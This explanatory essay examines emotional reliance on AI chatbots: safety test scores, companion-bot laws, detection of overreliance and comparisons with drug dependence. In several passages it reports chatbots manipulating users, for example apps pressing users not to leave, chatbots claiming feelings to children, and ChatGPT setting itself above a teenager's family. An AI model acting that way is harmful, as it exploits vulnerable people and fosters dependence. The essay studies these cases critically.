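OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. The table shows how scores have changed since. A score of 1 means every reply followed OpenAI's rules. The first row comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the next two from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) and the last from OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, which covers voice models.

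| Test of emotional reliance | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations, 2025 | 0.507 (GPT-5, August) | 0.976 (GPT-5, October) |
| Long conversations with a simulated user, 2026 | 0.989 (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 0.961 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Rules for under-18s, 2026 | 0.937 (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 0.921 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Difficult voice conversations | 0.88 (older voice mode) | 0.82 (GPT-Live-1) |

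The large improvement came in October 2025. In the three later comparisons, the newer model scored slightly lower, but no difference was statistically significant. OpenAI also saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried GPT-5.6 with real users.

The simulated conversations are probably the most realistic of these tests, because the simulated user responds to what the model writes and the score covers every reply. A score of 0.961 means about two bad replies in a conversation with 50 replies, although OpenAI chose hard cases and ordinary conversations should go better.

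OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that, for users of all ages, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. With users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, it should also refuse romantic roleplay and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 on the under-18 test of emotional reliance.

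*KI-Chatbots* (Nicolaus, 2026) describes an investigation, published in November by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, which found that some chatbots still claim to have feelings when they talk to children. ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI told a 13-year-old that reading a message made them sad and that they were delighted to help. This may not break OpenAI's rules, since a chatbot can claim to be sad without presenting itself as a replacement for friends.

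### Rerouting and break reminders

Since September 2025, ChatGPT has been able to switch to a reasoning model when a conversation becomes sensitive, for example when a user shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI made this change because reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently, according to its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*.

ChatGPT also suggests a break during long sessions. OpenAI's October announcement mentions these reminders and the rerouting but gives no test results for either. OpenAI introduced both within months of the retrained model, so if attachment fell overall, it would be unclear which of the three had caused it.

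Reminders triggered by session length will also miss many people who rely on AI. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for 20 minutes before bed every night for two years may never see one. Doctors similarly overlooked dependence in patients who took a steady dose of a tranquilliser.

### Anthropic's work on flattery

Anthropic has concentrated on other problems. Its *Protecting well-being of users* covers suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. In 2026 it reported that new training data had helped halve the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

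Less flattery might also reduce reliance, judging by Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. But Anthropic measured only Claude's replies, and nobody has checked whether users of Opus 4.7 rely on it any less.

### Laws on companion chatbots

All twelve state laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Ten also add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against engagement-maximising features, emotional manipulation and dependency. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. More may follow, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*,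 2026).

The two best-known laws rely heavily on reminders. California's SB 243 requires companies to remind users they know are minors to take a break, and to tell them that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours of continuous use. New York's first companion law requires companies to tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start and then at least every three hours. SB 243 also lets individuals sue (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*), so its enforcement doesn't depend only on regulators.

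Newer laws and proposals go further and regulate how a chatbot behaves.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California law of September 2026 | Signed | Developers must assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit |
| New York's S9051B | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Bans twelve companion features for users under 18 |
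| EU KIDS Act | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Companies must not simulate relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" |

According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), New York's new law forbids chatbots from suggesting to a child that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. It also bans flattery and messages that encourage secrecy. The state attorney general can sue, and a court could shut the chatbot down. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, adds that the law restricts chatbots from using what a child confided in an earlier conversation. In a memo, the law's sponsor complains of chatbots that act sad when young users leave, much like the companion apps that pleaded with users who said goodbye.

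Trials provide some support for parts of this law. Simulated emotion and friendliness increased attachment in the British trial, and flattery made people less satisfied with their friends in Ibrahim's trial. The case for restricting memory is weaker, because memory made little difference in the British trial. All the participants were adults, and children may react more strongly or differently.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. If a 15-year-old shows a chatbot her first short story, "this is a lovely opening" could be encouragement or flattery. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) predicts that adults will face age checks as well, because companies must either remove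 the restricted features in New York or establish that a user is an adult.

The European proposal, which covers general chatbots as well as companions, has a different difficulty. A company would have to judge whether a design is likely to create dependency. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a company can test for a harm that may only emerge over time. The tests in OpenAI's system cards can't detect such a harm, since they grade replies. A randomised trial like the British one could, at least for adults, if it ran for long enough. Regulators already expect something similar from drug companies.

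In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) objects that many chatbot bills copy age checks, content limits and bans that did not work for social media. She thinks the bills may cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Her objection applies less well to limits on simulated emotion, because a child could still use the chatbot for homework or advice.

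Most of the new rules protect only minors. An adult who relies on a companion chatbot gets a notice that it is an AI, help in a crisis, and whatever protection the company offers voluntarily.

### Detecting harmful reliance

A company could in principle step in only when someone's reliance becomes harmful, instead of limiting the AI's warmth for everyone. But it would have to recognise harmful reliance, and users' ratings are a poor guide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports Anthropic's search of about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI was undermining people's judgement. It describes people who repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and got complete messages to send, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. According to The Decoder's *Daddy, Master, Guru*, users at first gave positive ratings to the conversations that worried Anthropic. Long-term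 tranquilliser users also tended to call their tablets helpful.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to detect overreliance from what users write. It examines 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated. The researchers defined 14 behaviours that could indicate overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm. Teams of three to five people labelled every message. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but harm connected to the AI appeared in only 10.5%.

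The 63% figure sounds alarming mainly because it counts some very ordinary behaviours. One user was counted for asking a chatbot to talk about its life as a spy. Serious cases were much more concentrated, with five conversations containing about 60% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

The researchers then tested whether open AI models could detect the same behaviours. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

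| Behaviour | Times it occurred | Conversations | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Depending on the AI for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting the AI judge one's feelings | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Treating the AI as the only one who can meet one's needs | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Having no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
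| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily. Unfortunately, the two they failed to detect well, having no need for other people and returning compulsively, are the closest to displacement and addiction. Both were very rare in the data, so the models had few chances to find them. Compulsive use may also leave little trace in a conversation, and a record of when someone opens the app would probably show it better.

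A much larger share of the detectors' flags would also be wrong in real use, because the behaviour is rarer there. One in five test messages showed it, but only about 1.4% of users' messages in the full set of conversations showed dependence on the AI for comfort. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 real cases and 400 other messages. It finds 90 of the real cases and wrongly flags 10 of the other messages (2.5%), so 90% of its flags are correct. At the same rates, in 10,000 ordinary messages with 140 real cases, it would find 126 of them and wrongly flag about 247 other messages, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

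This calculation may be too pessimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included test messages that were easy to confuse with the behaviour. A company also wouldn't have to act on a single flag. Nguyen and colleagues recommend looking for patterns that recur and combine over time, such as growing dependence together with distress. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes a system for risks that become clear only over time, but so far it covers self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance.

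If a company mistakes a helpful relationship with an AI for dependence and interrupts it, a lonely person can lose some support for no reason. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. They also warn that monitoring for dependence requires reading people's most intimate conversations, and that a company could use the results to keep people engaged.

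Asking people directly avoids some of these problems. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced a 20-item questionnaire and tested it on 673 Chinese users. One of its four parts measures separation anxiety, which is closer to reliance than anything in OpenAI's published tests. The questionnaire measures the strength of a bond without assuming that the bond is harmful, so a high score wouldn't by itself justify intervening.

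### Reminders and nudges towards other people

Reminders that a chatbot is not human probably do little to weaken an existing attachment, because attached users generally know this already. Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 people with emotional ties to an AI. Some fully accepted that it was a program but still described it as caring about them, and it felt real to them because their own emotions were real. A notice every three hours may still help children, or adults who are confused about what they are talking to.

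Encouraging people to seek human company could do more, but it can also hurt. In one conversation that Nguyen and colleagues studied, an AI companion encouraged a woman to see a therapist. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. She might have felt that way whatever the companion wrote, but its advice reminded her of help she couldn't get. The companion also suggested that she confide in other people, and she said that doing so had helped.

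Some people object to such measures altogether. *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, an online discussion, quotes an instruction that Claude should be "especially careful to not allow the user to develop emotional attachment". One commenter replied that this is especially bad for users with no other relationships. A widower who talks to Claude because his friends have died may find it patronising to hear that he deserves human connection, and he may be right that he would otherwise have no one to talk to.

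A gentler option is to make the AI a little less personal without telling users how to live. People in the British trial gradually grew to like the cooler versions more, so users may not resent such a change for long. That is less certain for someone who already loves a particular companion, as the reaction to GPT-5 showed.

OpenAI could test reminders and nudges fairly cheaply in a randomised trial, since it already tries out new models on real users. It could show some adults break reminders, encourage others to contact a friend, and give the rest neither. After several months, it could ask everyone how lonely they are, how often they see other people and how they coped with a day without ChatGPT. It would need to analyse the results for people with few or no friends separately, because a nudge that helps most users could make those people feel worse.

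## Which mechanisms of drug dependence carry over to AI

Drug dependence is the obvious precedent for rules about "dependency" on chatbots, but it combines changes in the patient's cells, what the patient learns from each dose, and how companies and researchers behave. Reliance on AI can involve one of these without the others, so it makes sense to compare them one at a time.

In the table, "supported" means studies of AI or its users show that the mechanism operates, though not necessarily that it does much harm. "Plausible but untested" means the mechanism could operate with AI, but no study has settled whether it does. "Not transferable" means the mechanism needs something AI lacks.

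| Mechanism | Drug evidence | AI evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor adaptation and dangerous physical withdrawal | Stopping benzodiazepines abruptly can cause seizures | An AI puts no chemical into the body | Not transferable |
| Tolerance | Insomnia patients lost about 40% of a sedative's benefit in a week | Ratings of a warm AI fell by about 3 points out of 100 in a month | Plausible but untested |
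| Relief that reinforces use | A tablet ends the distress of a missed dose | Conversations ease loneliness, and a month of personal ones made people more inclined to confide in AI | Supported |
| Treatment that causes the symptom it treats | Healthy volunteers got heartburn after taking an acid suppressant | Chatbot use predicted later loneliness on one measure but not on another | Plausible but untested |
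| Withdrawal mistaken for the original problem | Doctors diagnosed a relapse and restarted the drug | Some teenagers delete a companion app, feel low and reinstall it | Plausible but untested |
| Short trials followed by long use | Antidepressant trials often last 6 to 12 weeks, while many people take the drugs for years | The main trials lasted three or four weeks, while about half of surveyed Character.AI users had used it for over a year | Supported |
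| Reliance on spontaneous reports | An official British review counted 28 dependent people in 17 years | Most evidence about quitting companion apps comes from Reddit | Supported |
| Commercial incentives | Purdue paid its sales staff large bonuses for selling more opioids | Five of six companion apps pressed users to stay when they said goodbye | Supported |
| Duration against dose | Patients became dependent on steady, ordinary doses | A break reduced loneliness more in people with older ChatGPT accounts, while daily minutes made no difference | Plausible but untested |

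Three of the four supported mechanisms are mistakes or motives of researchers and companies. They carry over easily because they never depended on chemistry.

### Fading appeal and lasting habits

People tire of most new things, so a chatbot can lose its appeal without anyone developing tolerance. Kirk and colleagues asked separately how helpful the AI was. Those ratings stayed about level over the month while the warm versions became less appealing, which looks more like fading novelty than tolerance.

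The results for emotional conversations look more like tolerance. Compared with people who debated politics, those who talked about their feelings found the AI less helpful over time, by 0.28 points a session, or about 5 points out of 100 over the month. Yet the gap in how much the two groups relied on it grew from 7 points to 10. Some participants may have run out of troubles to discuss, since the trial asked them to talk every weekday. A better test would let people decide how long to talk and measure whether they need longer conversations to get the same comfort.

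A habit can grow even if each conversation with an AI helps only a little. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones easier and others harder. After an AI answers kindly at midnight, friends who may be asleep or distracted seem less reliable. This is ordinary learning, much like getting used to a good bakery.

The drug version of the cycle is more troubling, because the next tablet relieves a symptom that the earlier tablets caused. There is little sign of this with AI so far, though the Stanford-led trial of a two-week break included few people who used ChatGPT for comfort.

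### Three reasons to feel worse without AI

Suppose a woman stops using a companion app after a year and feels terrible. She may be in withdrawal. She may be feeling the same loneliness that led her to the app, in which case she still needs help. Or she may have lost touch with friends while using it. The loneliness scores below are invented to illustrate how these cases would differ.

| Explanation | Before the app | After a year with it | First week without it | Three months without it |
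|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 50 | 40 | 65 | 50 |
| Continuing need | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Displacement | 50 | 55 | 65 | 65, unless she finds company again |

In all three cases she feels worse in her first week without the app than she did the week before, so she is likely to reinstall it and conclude that she needs it. To know which case is hers, she would need a score from before she started using it and another from months after she stopped. No study seems to have collected both scores for people who rely on AI for emotional support.

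Withdrawal from a chatbot wouldn't require any change in receptors. Someone who has ended every bad day for two years by talking to one may be out of practice at calming down alone, and may improve after a few difficult weeks without it. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody seems to have tested it.

How long someone has used an AI may matter more than how much they use it each day. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the related point that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in managing emotions. Researchers would have to follow new users for a year or longer to find out whether duration matters more.

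### Mistakes that researchers and companies can repeat

Like the official count of benzodiazepine dependence, research on AI companions relies heavily on what people choose to report, but here the error could go in either direction. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums about AI companions. Because the Character.AI forum was so large, they kept only those of its posts whose upvotes exceeded their downvotes by a set margin. A dramatic account of heartbreak would pass that filter more easily than a post about getting bored and deleting the companion. The sample would also miss anyone who talks to a companion every night but never posts.

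AI companies could avoid this mistake more easily than drug regulators could in the 1970s. Regulators couldn't see who took a tablet each night, whereas a company's servers record every session. The company could count how many people come back daily for two years, or leave and return within a week. It could then ask these people whether they are distressed, since the records wouldn't show that.

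Commercial incentives also work somewhat differently. Purdue's managers chose to hire more sales representatives and play down addiction, whereas an AI company could end up with a product that fosters attachment without anyone intending it. Developers typically train models on users' preferences in single conversations, where Kirk and colleagues found that a warm AI has its greatest advantage. In their trial, a developer who tested only the first session would have estimated that advantage at almost three times what it was a month later.

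Models became warmer for a while. Among the 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 that Kirk and colleagues tested, relationship-seeking scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. But companies don't always make their models warmer. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less flattering than its predecessor, and OpenAI kept working to reduce reliance after the protests.

Some companion apps seem more deliberate in encouraging frequent use. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes apps that unlock new abilities for users who visit more often, and chatbots that seem to need a daily visit. A user may then feel obliged to look after the companion while also wanting comfort from it.

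### How AI differs from any drug

Unlike a sedative, which can keep someone from learning to sleep without it but can't replace a friend, an AI can do some of what a friend does. According to Harvard's account of De Freitas's research, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

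Kirk and colleagues think displacement may describe their results better than severe dependency, because the AI took up people's time without measurably helping or harming them. Shi and colleagues worry that people who confide in an AI also get less practice at the skills friendship requires. The best evidence of lost skills comes from work and study. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and found signs that reliance on AI erodes users' abilities and that they perform worse when it is unavailable. Almost all of these studies were surveys, and it is unclear whether the same happens to a person's ability to comfort a friend or settle a quarrel.

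If relying on AI does displace friendships, the effect could last longer than drug withdrawal. A patient's receptors recover with time, but friends who have stopped calling may not start again.

A companion app can itself try to persuade users to stay as they are leaving, which a tablet can't do. Purdue needed people to persuade doctors. The app can also compare itself with the user's family. Shi and colleagues quote Senate testimony by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the testimony, ChatGPT wrote that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while it had seen everything and was "Still your friend."

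The same ability can help people rely less on an AI. Unlike a sedative, a chatbot can suggest phoning a sister or ask why someone has stopped mentioning their friends.

An AI company can change a companion overnight for everyone who uses it, whereas a drug company can't change tablets that people already have at home. Sometimes a regulator in another country prompts the change. Italy's regulator prompted Replika's 2023 change, and Boles reports that Italy fined the app's parent company €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app.

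A patient whose brand of sedative disappears can usually take another version of the same drug. An AI companion may have no such substitute because, as the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* points out, a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same one. But a company that finds a harmful design can correct it for every user within days, whereas British and American regulators took decades to warn doctors properly about benzodiazepines.

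Finally, nobody prescribes a chatbot. A man who drifts from work questions into talking about his marriage never decided to begin a treatment, so he has no dose, review date or agreed stopping point. Shi and colleagues suggest that chatbots should tell users when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support. Like the four-week limit on benzodiazepines, this notice might prompt someone to reconsider, but it could also irritate them, and nobody seems to have tested it.

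Chatbot users have no prescriber, which gives them the advantage of being able to stop without anyone's permission. In the Canadian benzodiazepine trial, some patients never tried to taper because their doctor or pharmacist discouraged it.

### Why there is no dosing schedule for AI

Clinicians set the dose reductions in a hyperbolic taper using a measured curve of dose and effect, and any slow taper gives receptors time to readapt. Neither principle provides a schedule for reducing reliance on AI, because nobody has measured such a curve for AI use and there are no drug-adapted receptors that need time to readjust.

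It isn't clear what counts as the dose of an AI companion. A person who talks to one for an hour a day could reduce it by cutting the minutes, skipping some days, making the companion less warm or turning off its memory. If she goes from 60 minutes to 30 but keeps the conversation just before sleep, she may have kept nearly everything that makes it hard to stop.

The warmth setting in the British trial is the closest thing to a measured dose, but it would be an unusual one to taper. Suppose a company lowered a user's setting from 1, the warmest, to 0 in equal steps. Attachment in the trial was highest at 0.5, so halfway through the taper, the user would have the version that people became most attached to. However, each participant had only one setting, so the trial can't show how a person would react as the warmth fell.

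Other parts of a good taper do not depend on receptors. Consent probably helped the opioid patients who tapered in I-WOTCH, and psychological support seemed to matter more than taper speed for people coming off antidepressants. Someone who gives up an AI companion also faces difficult nights, so consent and support could plausibly help for the same reasons. A replacement source of help may matter even more, because the AI often provided company that the person still wants. The Reddit accounts of people who replaced role-play with a hobby also suggest this.

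Gradual reduction could still be the wrong choice for some people. They may find it harder to decide every evening whether to open an app than to stop outright, as patients did with headache drugs.

### Whether reliance on AI is an addiction

Some psychologists think claims of attachment and addiction to AI go well beyond the evidence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who concluded that 12 studies of robots and chatbots do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

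In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, draws on it for the confidence to explore the world, and is upset by separation. Liking a chatbot and using it often isn't enough to meet this definition. Addiction requires losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing it despite real harm, so using a chatbot for reassurance doesn't qualify by itself.

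*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) raises similar doubts about how studies measure addiction. It notes that at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction exist, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. A questionnaire based on those criteria can easily make an ordinary habit resemble drug use.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for six signs of behavioural addiction in Reddit posts, one of which was using the AI to change one's mood. This sign appeared in 38% of cases involving a romantic AI partner. People also change their mood by phoning a friend after a bad day, so reports of disrupted lives are better evidence of a problem. These reports were more common with AI "coaches" (25%) and "guardians" (19%), but the researchers inferred the disruption from posts and did not examine anyone.

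*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some other scales may confuse emotional dependence with dependence on a useful tool. A programmer who can't meet deadlines without AI and a widow who can't get through the evening without it might get the same score. Dagnino and colleagues found that some studies treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others used "dependence" for something milder.

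Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that chatbot use can fit a behavioural addiction framework even though it involves no intoxicating substance. Gambling shows that this kind of addiction is possible, but that doesn't establish that many chatbot users are addicted. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the grief and anger after Replika's 2023 change to withdrawal. But people also feel grief and anger when a partner leaves them, so these reactions alone don't show addiction.

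The records of the original search for Impram and colleagues' review did not survive, so they had to check and partly rebuild their set of studies, and they don't claim it is complete. The review also covers work only up to 2025, too early to include the Stanford-led trial. Even allowing for these gaps, the evidence needed to show addiction is still missing. Researchers would have to follow individual users and find people who keep trying to cut down, fail, and continue despite clear harm. Some Reddit users describe this, so it probably happens, but nobody knows how often.

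The objection therefore largely succeeds against the word "addiction". It is much weaker against the claim that some people find it hard to go without an AI, because dependence on a drug doesn't require addiction either. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* uses "dependence" only where people have lost control or their lives have suffered. By that definition, a woman who takes the same sedative every night, functions well, and becomes ill when the pharmacy runs out is not dependent. Doctors in the 1970s made a similar mistake by looking for drug-seeking and rising doses. A researcher who looks only for addicted chatbot users could likewise find few and miss people with a steady nightly habit.

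### Relying on friends and therapists

Many people rightly rely on a good source of support. A man who calls his sister every evening would be miserable if she stopped answering, but he doesn't have a disorder. Distress at separation is part of a normal human bond, so it seems unfair to treat it as a symptom only when the other party is an AI. Some users may have nobody else to turn to. One user quoted by Neuroscience News wondered "why humanity refused me the kindness that a robot was offering me".

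This argument is right about distress. People's distress when an AI companion disappears shows that they valued it, and perhaps that the company treated them badly, but not that they would have been better off without it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those with a better relationship with their companion showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. A survey of happily married couples would probably find roughly the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the companions were harmful.

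The comparison with a sister is less convincing in other respects. No company can replace her personality overnight. She can notice that her brother has stopped mentioning his friends, and she has her own reasons to want him to have friends. She also sometimes needs his help, which gives him practice at caring for another person.

Therapists are a closer comparison, since they also listen without asking for the same in return. But a therapist normally sets goals with the client and is supposed to notice when therapy has stopped helping. Good therapists often aim to get clients to the point where they no longer need therapy. Companion apps usually aren't designed with that goal, and a company that charges a monthly subscription loses revenue when a user no longer needs its app.

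These differences matter more for some people than for others. Imagine a housebound woman of 80 and a student of 20 who each talk to an AI for an hour every evening and would be equally upset to lose it. The woman has outlived most of her friends but still phones her daughter on Sundays. The student used to spend those evenings with his flatmates. They would score the same on a questionnaire about distress or hours of use, but only the student has given up time with other people for the AI. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* suggests that the danger arises when an AI becomes the dominant, easiest or most predictable source of comfort, because people may then lose the motivation to pursue relationships that take more effort.

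Some newer measures try to make this distinction. The editorial on irreplaceable AI describes a 15-item scale, developed with 1,259 people, that measures closeness to an AI separately from using it in place of human contact. The woman and the student might get similar scores for closeness but very different ones for replacement.

The editorial also hypothesizes that the harmful cases are those in which people can't adapt when a particular AI relationship is disrupted, and remain distressed or unable to manage daily life. This would need careful testing, because widows and widowers also struggle to adapt, and being unable to replace a particular person is a large part of loving them.

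A person can rely heavily on an AI without having a problem. Reliance becomes a problem if the AI no longer helps, if it has displaced something the person values, or if the person wants to stop and can't. The same is true of a sedative, but with AI, displacement probably deserves more attention.

### Whether medical language leads to forced removal

Calling something a dependence can encourage people in authority to take it away, as when some American states turned cautious advice on opioids into strict dose limits. Legislators who hear that users are "dependent" on a chatbot might order companies to shut it off. The users would have little say, particularly if others saw their attachment as an illness.

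Some researchers already choose their words to avoid implying that emotional dependence on AI is a clinical disorder. The study of loneliness and AI companions that warned about easy comfort renamed its main measure from "pathological emotional dependency" to "problematic emotional dependence", and it stresses that a high score is not a diagnosis. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of what happens when companions change or disappear, also cautions that the evidence doesn't establish a clinical disorder.

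But avoiding medical language has risks too. The milder term "discontinuation symptoms" did not keep patients from coming off antidepressants too fast, and if anything it made a four-week taper seem reasonable.

Companies have also removed AI companions without using medical language to justify it. Neither Replika's 2023 change nor the retirement of GPT-4o was based on a claim that users were dependent. If the companies had thought of their users as dependent, they might have had more reason to give proper notice and help people through the change, since doctors who recognise physical dependence are told not to stop the drug suddenly.

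"Addiction" is a more dangerous word than "dependence" because it suggests that the user has lost control and that someone else should take over. "Dependence", as doctors now use it, means that stopping may hurt even a sensible person who has done nothing wrong, which is a reason to let that person decide whether and how fast to stop.
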